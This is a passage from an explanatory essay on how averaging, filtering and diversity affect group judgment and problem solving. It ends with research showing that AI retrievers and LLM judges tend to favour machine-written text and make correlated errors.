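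Even the assumption that ρ stays the same favors the filter. In the original crowd, each person's variance of 1 consists of 0.05 from errors that everyone shares and 0.95 from individual errors. When the variance falls to 0.6, ρ stays at 0.05 only if the shared part falls to 0.03. If the filter reduced only the individual part, the shared part would stay at 0.05 and ρ would rise to 0.083.

| Crowd | Individual error variance | ρ | Effective number of judges | Error variance of the mean |
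|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 people | 1 | 0.05 | 16.8 | 0.0595 |
| 20 people, same correlation | 0.6 | 0.05 | 10.3 | 0.0585 |
| 20 people, only personal scatter reduced | 0.6 | 0.083 | 7.7 | 0.0775 |
| 20 people, more similar mistakes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.144 |

A large crowd has already averaged away most of its personal scatter, so it gains little from a filter that reduces scatter further.

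Filtering is much more likely to help when the crowd's errors are already highly correlated. If the errors of a hundred people correlate at 0.4, the error variance of their mean is 0.406. A filter that keeps twenty people with an individual error variance of 0.6 then improves the average as long as the correlation between their errors, ρ, stays below about 0.66. The original crowd's average was only about as accurate as that of 2.5 independent judges, so filtering could remove little independence. The same filter can therefore help a group of analysts who all read the same reports and harm a crowd of strangers.

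A filter can also reduce correlation. Suppose that fifty of the hundred people repeat one rumoured figure, whose error has a variance of 1, while the other fifty make independent estimates that are each just as accurate. The error variance of the overall mean is 0.255. Removing everyone who repeated the rumour reduces it to 0.02, even though the crowd is half the size and its members are no more accurate. This only works if the curator can recognise copies. A curator that treats repetition as a sign of reliability would keep the copies and remove independent estimates instead.

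Neither averaging nor filtering removes a bias that everyone shares. If all one hundred people guess too high by 0.5, this adds 0.5², or 0.25, to every result in the last column of the table. The expected squared error rises to 0.3095 for the unfiltered crowd and to 0.3085 for the twenty people with unchanged correlation. If only some people have the bias, a filter can reduce the crowd's bias by removing them, or increase it by removing people who don't have it.

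### Selecting people by past accuracy

Small crowds chosen for their past accuracy can be more accurate than large ones. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) ranked people by the accuracy of their earlier estimates and compared three strategies: following the top-ranked person, averaging everyone, and averaging a few of the highest-ranked people, usually three to six. They tested these strategies on 40 experimental data sets, with nearly 1,400 participants and 31,700 estimates of things such as temperatures, distances and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. The small crowd was almost always more accurate than the top-ranked person and regularly more accurate than a much larger crowd. The published version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), extended the analysis to 90 data sets and found that five knowledgeable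 judges did well in a wide range of settings.

Relying on a single top performer is risky because past success is partly luck. Mannes and colleagues mention the economist Sung Won Sohn, whose forecasts for the second half of 2005 were the most accurate in a panel of roughly fifty. For the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Averaging the forecasts of several good performers gives some protection against picking one who was merely lucky.

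The effective number of judges helps explain why five people can be enough. If errors correlate at 0.4, five people are equivalent to 1.9 independent judges and fifty are equivalent to 2.4. The five can match the fifty's accuracy if their individual error variance is about 21% lower and their errors are no more correlated. If errors correlate at only 0.05, their variance must be about 71% lower.

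Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, tested the idea on a much larger crowd, players of the English Premier League's official fantasy football game. These players, called managers, each pick a team of real footballers and name one as captain each week, whose points count double. The researchers ranked 61,635 managers using only their experience and results from earlier seasons. They then took groups of every size from the top of the ranking and found each group's most popular captain for each week of the 2012/13 season.

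The most popular captains among all 61,635 managers earned about 280 points over the season, compared with an average of 212 for copying one randomly chosen manager. The most popular captains among the top 10,000 managers, or any smaller top group, earned more than 300. Selecting good managers doesn't fully explain the gain, because 93% of the top 10,000 earned less than 300 with their own choices. The test covered a single season, and managers could choose a captain only from their own team, so their votes were an imperfect record of whom they thought best.

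Goldstein and colleagues also derived a rule for when another voter helps. If voters are independent and about equally noisy, a newcomer improves a large group when the newcomer's advantage over a coin toss is at least half the group's average advantage. If the group's members are right 70% of the time on average, adding someone who is right 60% of the time helps, but adding someone who is right 59% of the time doesn't. In one of their examples, the best voter is right 80% of the time and each further voter is slightly worse, though always better than a coin toss. Accuracy peaks at 61 voters, and a crowd of thousands does worse than the best voter alone. A curator that found and excluded the weakest voters would make this crowd more accurate.

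### Contribution is different from accuracy

A person whose own guess is inaccurate can still make the crowd's average more accurate. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure each person's contribution by subtracting the crowd's score without them from its score with them. The same method works on the five guesses of 70, 90, 95, 105 and 140. Without the 140, the mean falls to 90 and the crowd's squared error rises from 0 to 100. The error rises to about 56 without the 70, and to less than 2 without either the 95 or the 105. The two least accurate people contribute the most, and the filter that kept the middle three removed both of them.

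A large contribution on a single question may be luck, so Budescu and Chen average each person's contribution over many questions. They used a public forecasting website where 1,233 volunteers estimated the probabilities of 104 events in areas such as politics, business and military affairs. They scored forecasts from 0 to 100, and someone who always answered 50% would score 75. They calculated the weights for each event from all the other events. They considered only the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, and kept the 220 or so whose average contribution was positive.

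| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.3 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 86.5 |
| All 420 people, equal weights | 83.7 |
| Top 220 by own past score, weighted by that score | 80.1 |
| All 420 people, weighted by own past score | 77.4 |

Weighting by contribution removed about 28% of the gap between the plain average and a perfect score. Much of the gain came from choosing whom to include, since weighting those people equally did almost as well. On 90 later events, contribution weighting raised the average score from 83.6 to 87.9 and beat the plain average on 71 of them, although it did worse on economic questions. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament.

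Surprisingly, weighting by past score did worse than not weighting at all. Budescu and Chen point out that forecasters' judgments are highly correlated, so nearly everyone scores well on some events and badly on others. A person's score is therefore a poor measure of what they know that others don't. Contribution rewards people who are right when most of the crowd is wrong. Mannes and colleagues and Goldstein and colleagues did succeed with people's own past results, but people in the experiments and the football game faced the same tasks. The volunteers on the website chose which events to forecast, so their raw scores are harder to compare.

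Selecting forecasters can't add knowledge that the crowd lacks. In a second study, Budescu and Chen used professional forecasts of European inflation and economic growth from 1999 to 2011. For inflation, the plain average scored 57.9 and an average of the six top contributors scored 62.6, but groups of fewer than three did worse than the plain average. For growth, contribution weighting scored 54.5, below the 57.15 a forecaster would get by giving every range of outcomes the same probability.

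### Track records and writing style

All these methods compare people's earlier answers with what turned out to be true. They require contributors who keep the same identity over time, questions that eventually get answers, and enough of those answers to separate skill from luck. Ten answers may be too few. If home teams win 60% of their games, someone who always bets on the home team has a 37% chance of getting five or fewer of ten games right.

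A curator that ranks comments by style has no information about whether a writer's earlier claims were right, or whether their errors tend to match other people's. Mannes and colleagues cite research in which people looking for experts were misled by confidence and talkativeness. Some researchers instead give more weight to people whose probabilities are internally consistent, which can be checked without a track record.

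Filtering by style makes the mean less accurate even if style has nothing to do with accuracy. In the break-even example, keeping only twenty of the hundred people raises the error variance of the mean from 0.0595 to 0.0975, if their individual error variance stays at 1 and their correlation at 0.05. The correlation may also rise if the people who write alike learned from the same sources. At a correlation of 0.2, the error variance would be 0.24, about four times that of the unfiltered crowd.

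## Problem solving by diverse groups

Votes and averages combine answers that people have already reached. But when engineers improve a design or scientists look for a drug, one person finds an improvement, someone else builds on it, and the group keeps the best result so far. A wild suggestion does less damage here than a wild guess does to an average, because the others can ignore it, but the group can stop improving if everyone gets stuck at the same point.

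### A relay around a ring

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, built the best-known model of this kind of work. Diversity in their model means differences in how people search, whereas in Page's diversity prediction theorem it means the variance of their estimates. The model has four parts:

1. A ring of 2,000 points represents the possible solutions to a problem. Each point has a random value between 0 and 100.
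2. A problem solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as (3, 7, 12). Starting at point 100, this solver checks point 103 and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks 7 points ahead of wherever it stands, then 12, then 3 again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value.
3. A solver's score is the average value of its stopping points over all 2,000 possible starts.
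4. A group works as a relay. The second solver starts where the first one stopped, and the relay goes round until no member can find an improvement.

Hong and Page compared the ten highest-scoring of the 1,320 (12 × 11 × 10) possible solvers with ten chosen at random. In one typical run, the best ten averaged 87.1 when working alone and the random ten averaged 85.6. As a group, the random ten reached 94.7 and the best ten 93.2. Over 50 trials, the random groups averaged 94.5 and the best groups 92.6. The best solvers tend to use the same step lengths, so they get stuck at the same points.

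The random group's 2.0-point lead grew to 2.6 points when steps could be up to 20 long, which made more kinds of solver possible. It shrank to 0.9 points when each group had 20 members instead of 10, because the 20 best solvers resembled each other less than the 10 best did.

### How much the theorem assumes

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which is easier to follow with a smaller example. This one, taken from Álvaro Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* with the values rescaled, has four solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100.

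| Starting value | Solver A stops at | Solver B stops at | Solver C stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

A is the best solver, but two copies of A do no better than one. A and B together always reach 100. For example, starting from 25, A moves to 50, B moves to 75, and A moves to 100. B and C have the same score alone, but adding B to A raises the average from 75 to 100, while adding C leaves it at 75. As with averaged estimates, you can't tell from a solver's own score how much it would add to a group.

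The theorem needs these conditions:

- All solvers agree on the value of every solution, and none ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver finds the best solution from every start.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can improve on it.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Under these conditions, Hong and Page proved that there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best solvers from a bigger random pool. A large enough random group eventually includes every kind of solver, so it can't get stuck before reaching the optimal solution. As the pool grows, it contains more copies of the single best solver, until the group of best solvers contains only those copies.

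In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson considered the theorem trivial. She represented six kinds of solver by the faces of a die. Fifty rolls almost certainly include every face, so the random group has all six kinds. Ten thousand rolls include far more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the best fifty are identical. So the theorem amounts to the claim that the best solver plus five others outperform the best solver alone. Thompson also found that the theorem was false as published, because solvers could alternate forever between two equally good solutions. It holds if no two solutions have the same value.

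Hong and Page had acknowledged that the identical copies came from simplifying the theorem for publication. In a more general version, they wrote, the best solvers are similar but not necessarily identical. Romaniega objects that copies of a person would divide the work instead of repeating it, and that the theorem's conditions imply a large random group will always agree unanimously on the right answer. He offers a rival theorem, without copies, in which ability matters more than diversity.

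In the example above, solvers B and C together outperform A, although one of his objections is that no group without A can. They reach 75 from each of the three lower starts, which gives them an average of 81.25 against A's 75. Two weaker solvers can beat the best one if they get stuck in different places, although the theorem doesn't show how often this happens among real people.

### Randomness, coverage and expertise

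The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem, and other researchers have reproduced its result, but they disagree about the explanation. Thompson attributes the result to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and these groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

That measure compares step lengths position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. A group can get the maximum diversity rating while using only half of the available step lengths. Thompson's two printed sample groups differ much more in the steps they cover. Her ten best solvers together use 10 of the available lengths from 1 to 20, while her ten random solvers use 19.

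Grim, Singer and colleagues argue in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few* that this coverage explains the random group's success. They assembled groups that repeated as few step lengths as possible, and these groups beat random ones in every setting they tested. On this account, diversity helps if it means having more distinct things to try.

Grim and colleagues also questioned whether the best solvers on Hong and Page's ring had any real ability. Neighbouring points on that ring have unrelated values, so a solver that does well on one ring may just be lucky. The correlation between solvers' scores on two rings was only 0.16. They then made the rings smoother by assigning random values only every few points and connecting them with slopes. When the random values were two points apart on average, the correlation rose to 0.96, which looks much more like expertise.

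The result reversed on smoother rings. When the average spacing exceeded about four points, the nine best solvers slightly outperformed nine random ones. At a spacing of six, the best solvers scored 0.760 and the random ones 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random groups did better again when the number of step lengths solvers could choose from was at least roughly three times the spacing.

The results also depended on how the group worked together. When all the members searched at the same time and then continued from the best point anyone had found, mixed groups did best. In groups of nine, having three or four experts was better than having none or all nine. Someone choosing contributors for a problem therefore needs to know how much skill carries over from similar problems and how many approaches the experts share.

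### When sharing results too quickly backfires

In Hong and Page's model, everyone can see immediately how good a solution is. Scientists usually have to find out by experiment, and early results may mislead them. In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled a community of scientists choosing between two options, such as two medical treatments. Each scientist tests the treatment that currently looks better, sees the results of the colleagues they are linked to, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. When every scientist saw all the results, the community settled on an answer faster but was wrong more often than when each scientist saw only two neighbours' results.

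In a simplified case, the standard treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%. Six doctors each try the new treatment on ten patients, and a doctor abandons it after seeing a cure rate below 50%. If they pool all sixty results, the rate falls below 50% about 4.5% of the time. All six then stop using the new treatment, so no new results can correct the mistake.

A doctor who sees results from only their own ten patients is misled more often, about 17% of the time, but all six doctors are misled together only about one time in 47,000. At least one doctor nearly always keeps testing, and those results can later persuade the others if the doctors stay in contact.

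Diversity protects the community only if it is temporary. Zollman found that stubborn scientists can also keep a neglected option under study, but that a community of stubborn members with few links between them may never agree on the better option. Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that mechanisms that keep scientists exploring can delay agreement on theories that work.

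In 2017 the philosophers Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran Zollman's model over a wider range of settings and found that limited communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data per round and options of nearly equal quality. If the new treatment in the six doctors' case cured 80% of patients, the pooled results would mislead them less than one time in a million, so they would lose almost nothing by sharing everything. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (2024) describes a similar pattern in research on group problem solving, where fewer links help mainly on complex tasks.

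### Adding a shared AI tool

Researchers studying AI's effect on science have used another model, the NK landscape. It represents a plan as N yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on K of the others. Suppose a town could make two changes to its bus service, selling tickets through an app and replacing its scheduled buses with buses on request. Either change alone makes the service worse, but both together make it better. A town that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never find the better service. A larger K creates more such traps.

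With 20 choices there are over a million possible plans. In simulations, each researcher starts with a random plan, changes one choice at a time and sometimes copies a more successful neighbour. Lazer and Friedman found in 2007 that frequent copying improves results in the short run but worsens them in the long run, because everyone settles on the same early success. In *Better than Best* (2023), Wu found that copying any plan better than one's own can work better than copying the best one, as long as researchers don't copy too often.

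In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025) gave 100 simulated researchers an AI tool that could advise on four of the 20 choices in their plans. A shared version gave any researcher who asked a top performer's settings for those four choices. A personalised version tried all 16 combinations and recommended the one that worked best with the researcher's existing plan. Researchers adopted advice only if it improved their plan, but asking used up a turn. O'Brien and colleagues varied how often researchers asked and whether the tool replaced copying from neighbours or independent exploration.

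When the tool replaced exploration, communities with the shared version always did worst. Its advice often didn't fit the rest of a researcher's plan, so researchers rejected it and wasted a turn. When it replaced copying, the shared version produced fast early progress, but the community then settled on an inferior plan.

The personalised tool helped when researchers asked it for advice in about a quarter of the turns when they could. When they asked in three quarters of those turns, it too led to premature agreement, and when it replaced exploration, the community did worse than one without AI. At this higher rate, communities did best when only half the researchers had the personalised tool, because the others kept exploring and their discoveries spread. On a more rugged landscape, with K raised from 5 to 10, frequent use of the personalised tool helped.

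In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin examined when a shared tool helps. They divided the 20 choices into ten that an AI tool can advise on, such as how to predict a molecule's properties, and ten that it can't, such as how to involve patients in a trial. They varied how often teams used the tool, how many choices a team could explore unaided, and how separate the two halves were, measured by the share of dependencies between choices that stay within one half.

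The shared tool passed on the AI-related half of the best team's plan. It improved the final result when teams used it in moderation and at least 80% of dependencies stayed within one half of the plan. When 70% or fewer did, the tool made little difference at best and did harm when teams used it often. It reduced the diversity of plans by 25% on average, including in settings where it improved the final result.

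The tool's early benefits could be misleading. On fully separable problems, average quality rose by more than 20% in the first tenth of the simulation. Teams that could explore only five choices themselves often kept a small part of that gain, but teams that could explore fifteen often ended up with worse plans than they would have found without AI.

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. Randomisation drew advice from any of the top 10% of teams instead of the single best, and it helped only when the two halves were largely separate. Personalisation, which recommended the single most useful change for each team, helped across all degrees of separation and preserved diversity when teams used it sparingly. It worked even better when teams concentrated their exploration on the choices the AI could not advise on. But this tool had access to each team's full plan and the true value of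 every change, which no real system has.

### Hiding rough or unusual proposals

None of these models includes a curator that filters proposals, but they suggest how one could make a group perform worse. Suppose solvers A, B and C from the earlier table post their results on a forum, and the curator hides B's posts because they are badly written. The group's average falls from 100 to 75. Hiding C's posts instead would leave the average at 100. B and C do equally well on their own, so even a curator with perfect records of their past scores couldn't tell which one the group needs.

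The models give no reason to keep every bad proposal visible. Solvers on the ring and the NK landscape reject any change that makes their own solution worse, so hiding such changes would not worsen their results and could save them turns. Hiding proposals does harm when it removes improvements or the work of people who search in an uncommon way. But real readers, unlike these solvers, can take one good idea from a proposal that is poor overall.

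A curator could also do harm by showing everyone the same excellent proposal too early. Doing so may be right for a simple problem with a close deadline, but when a problem is hard and its parts depend on each other, the simulations support showing people different promising proposals that fit what each is working on. In simulations by Gomez and Lazer (2019), reported in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, groups did best in the long run when people with similar knowledge stayed together, because this kept the wider population varied. A forum might get a similar effect by letting separate groups develop their proposals before it ranks them all together.

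These conclusions depend on solvers being able to recognise an improvement. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that real researchers may adopt bad advice and discover the damage much later. People may also disagree about what counts as an improvement. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) notes that scientists can judge the same evidence differently because their values or research goals differ.

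Hong and Page's model also leaves out communication, although people who think about a problem in very different ways may struggle to understand each other's solutions. A curator that rewrites a rough proposal clearly could help, if it keeps the unusual idea intact. The model doesn't include spam, deception or the time needed to read thousands of submissions either, so it can't show whether the benefits of filtering submissions outweigh the loss of a few good proposals.

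## What AI rankers and judges prefer

A group can miss the proposal it needs if rough proposals are hidden, but AI curation causes this harm only if AI curators score rough writing lower. Researchers have tested whether they do, using neural retrievers, which find passages for search engines and chatbots, and LLMs that choose between texts or grade them. A "preference" here means a tendency to score one kind of text higher than another.

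### How a neural retriever scores a passage

Older search engines count the words that a query and a passage share. A neural retriever turns each of them into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, then multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products:

score = Σ qᵢ × dᵢ

Here q is the query's embedding and d is the passage's. If each embedding had only two numbers, then for a query at (2, 1), a passage at (3, 1) would score 7 and a passage at (1, 3) would score 5, so the first would rank higher.

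Many retrievers learn their embeddings from relevance labels. People mark which passages answer a query, and training adjusts the embeddings until those passages score higher than others. Anything that separates the two groups helps the retriever do this. If the passages people marked also tend to be more fluent, fluency can become part of the score:

score ≈ match in meaning + advantage of style

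Two passages with the same meaning tie on the first part, so even a slight difference in style can decide which one ranks higher.

Perplexity is a common measure of fluency. It shows how badly a language model predicts a text, word by word:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it))

N is the number of words, and p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. If every word had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and if each had a probability of 1/50, it is 50. Tidy, conventional prose has low perplexity. In the example of the closed bridge, Asha's faultlessly written comment would probably have a lower perplexity than Ben's misspelled one, even though only Ben's dates are consistent.

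### Relevance labels and LLM-written passages

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with LLM-written versions of the same content. For each query, it weighted the top five results by rank, with higher places counting more, and subtracted the LLM-written share from the human-written share. Scores can range from −1 (all LLM) to +1 (all human). For example, a ranking with human passages in first, third and fifth place and LLM passages in second and fourth scores +0.28.

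The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured LLM-written passages on all 14 datasets, by 0.01 to 0.34. The other eight were mixed, so neural retrievers don't all share this preference. One general-purpose model, BCE, favoured human text on 12 datasets, while another, GTE, favoured LLM text on 13.

To test whether the labels were responsible, Huang and colleagues took three retrievers trained without labels and trained each further on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with labelled passages. The table shows the results on MS MARCO itself.

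| Retriever | Before training on labels | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.280 | +0.012 |
| E5 (unsupervised version) | +0.094 | −0.044 |
| SimCSE | +0.384 | −0.053 |

Contriever started with a clear preference for human text and ended up nearly neutral. Across all 14 datasets, 34 of the 42 results moved towards LLM text. The other eight started with a preference for LLM text, which weakened but did not disappear.

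The labels may have this effect because the passages people marked as relevant in MS MARCO have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, and LLM-written passages have lower perplexity than human ones. But perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in the retrievers' scores, with a correlation of only −0.02 to −0.03 over about 57.6 million query-passage pairs. Most of that variation presumably comes from differences in topic, so style could still matter between passages that say the same thing. Perplexity also captures only part of style. In the embeddings, the average difference between LLM and human versions points in a similar direction to the difference between relevant and other passages, which suggests that the retrievers respond to more than predictability.

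Huang and colleagues tried two ways to reduce retrievers' preference for LLM text. The first changed the passages that a retriever learns to score low. When these came only from passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, they were about as polished as the passages it learns to score high. The average preference for LLM text was then 0.023, compared with 0.097 under standard training, but the retriever also became worse at finding relevant passages. The second method, which needs no retraining, removes from each passage's embedding the part that lies along the average difference between LLM and human text embeddings. On five datasets, this cut the average preference by 90% for one retriever and by a third to a half for the other four.

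Search engines that match words, by contrast, favour documents whose vocabulary resembles the query's. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that these systems favour human-written documents when people write the queries, and LLM-written documents when an LLM has rephrased them. If AI agents do more of people's searching, even these search engines could start to favour LLM-written text.

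Most of the neural retrievers date from 2020 to 2023, and Llama 2, a 2023 LLM, generated the passages in the main tests. The second remedy also worked on text from a newer model, Qwen3-32B, in 23 of 25 cases. But a commercial search engine in 2026 may use different training data and many other signals, so these effects may be larger or smaller there.

### LLMs choosing between descriptions

A retriever scores each passage, but an LLM can also compare two texts directly, as it might when it shops or reads for someone. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues published a test of what they called AI–AI bias. It covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with one description by a person and one by each of five LLMs. The same five LLMs then chose between the human and the machine description, seeing each pair in both orders.

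The LLMs chose the machine-written text about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films, according to the counts in Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. For products, the contrast with human judges was large:

| Author of the product description | Chosen by the five LLMs | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77–95% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55–76% | 29% |

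People usually preferred the description that a person had written, so the LLMs were not simply recognising what human readers would like.

An LLM might favour its own writing or machine writing in general. If each model favoured only its own style, a forum could partly offset these preferences by using several models. Żatuchin re-analysed almost 22,000 of the choices to separate the two possibilities, testing whether models chose their own descriptions more often than expected. The expected rate allows for some authors being popular with every model and for some models choosing machine text more often than others.

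They did so by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The test would have detected a five-point advantage 97% of the time, so a large advantage is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The models appear to share a preference for machine-written text, and averaging their judgments would not remove it. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the data are public.

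The order of the texts also affected the models' choices. In the runs that recorded order, it alone decided a median of 40% of the pairs. One model chose the second film summary nine times in ten. Since each pair appeared in both orders, this bias pulls the percentages towards 50% and may hide some of the preference for machine text.

The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. All are from 2024 or earlier, which makes them very old by the standards of late 2026. The bias in current models could be much larger or smaller.

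### Polish and content in papers, summaries and stories

Descriptions written by people and by LLMs may differ in content as well as wording, so isolating the effect of polish requires changing the wording and keeping the content. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this as part of a simulation of scientific peer review. An LLM reworded human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, and the average score from an LLM reviewer rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10 when 40% of the text was reworded. The acceptance threshold was 6, so a gain of a quarter of a point could change the decision on a borderline paper.

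The main simulation compared 100 human papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with papers that an LLM wrote on the same topics. The LLM reviewer accepted 78% of the LLM-written papers and 49% of the human ones. This gap is more troubling because the LLM had not run any experiments. Li and colleagues had it predict the results and write them up, because LLMs' coding ability was limited and experiments take a long time to run. When human annotators compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, they judged the human paper better in 57% of cases and the LLM paper better in 33%.

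The reviewer also responded to quality. In a separate check on 100 human-written papers, it correctly predicted the conference's decisions 74% of the time. It therefore seems to have considered polish in addition to quality. The main tests used DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewer, and the same patterns appeared with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5.

Li and colleagues also found that human papers whose abstracts contained more words about problems such as bias, risk and attacks received lower scores. Some of these papers still failed after five rounds of revision, although their real reviewers had rated them around the middle of the scale and the conference had accepted one of them. LLM-written papers, which discussed such subjects more positively, tended to score higher when they used more of these words. This is a correlation in a small sample, and the papers that discussed problems may have differed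 in other ways. If the pattern holds up, a well-written critical claim could still score lower because of its message.

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine small LLMs to choose between a human and a machine summary of an article, both about the same length. They counted a choice only if the model made it again when the order of the summaries was swapped. The models rarely chose the human summary. Eight of the nine preferred the machine summary more strongly when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one. When the wording was similar, the models tended to choose by position instead. Fang and colleagues did not have people compare the same summaries, so the machine summaries may simply have been better.

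*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared human and LLM ratings of 100 short stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 from newer LLMs, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. People and an LLM judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without being told who had written them. People gave the two groups similar ratings, and rated the machine stories clearly higher on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The LLM judge rated the machine stories higher on all 11, and gave every machine story a perfect score on six qualities, including originality.

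The LLM judge's ratings of surprise in the human stories had almost no correlation with people's ratings (a rank correlation of 0.01). Its ratings of elaboration matched theirs best, at 0.31. A curator like this might reward detail while overlooking what readers find unexpected. The machine stories came from recent models, but the study used only one open LLM as a judge, and the human and machine stories were written from different prompts.

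### Whether several curators restore variety

A platform worried about one model's preferences could use several models, or different platforms could use different ones. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of LLMs to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

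Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

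κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. They grouped similarly accurate models from different developers and found that κ was higher within the more capable groups.

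Part of this trend may come from the tests. If an answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will appear to share a mistake. This matters more for the best models because they make few real errors. Multiple-choice questions also give every model the same tempting wrong answers, while a curator of public comments faces a much wider range of possible mistakes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured how well LLM judges from 2026 picked the better of two answers on 400 pairs. The six leading models in the table are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three versions of Gemini.

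| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, because the two groups tended to fail on different pairs. It also made the majority vote slightly more accurate, but the three best models alone still did better. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. A more varied set of curators can therefore be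 better or worse than a few excellent ones, depending on how much less accurate the added curators are.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors either. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges from 2.18 to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth four to six independent judges on the same tasks, about twice as many as the nine LLMs. A forum that replaced a team of human moderators with a panel of LLMs might therefore lose independence even if each LLM were as accurate as a moderator. LLMs can make similar errors in forecasting too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation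 of about 0.77 between three LLMs' forecasting errors.

Still, using several models helps people whom a single model would exclude. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who use LLMs to rank the same applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If every employer uses the same model, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. With 20 employers who each pick a model at random, about 20% get none. If the employers' rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. The total number of interviews is the same in all three cases. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, and accurate employers would have rejected many of them even if they ranked applicants independently.

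### From machine prose to minority views

An AI ranker can prefer machine-written prose without being biased against minority views. In the retrieval tests, both versions of a passage said the same thing. A person with an unpopular opinion could ask an LLM to polish the wording and might then rank above someone who expressed the majority view clumsily. The preference would reduce the variety of views only if people with uncommon views also wrote less like LLMs. This might be true of people who write in a dialect or a second language, because their sentences may be harder for a language model to predict. The studies of retrieval and product descriptions did not compare such groups.

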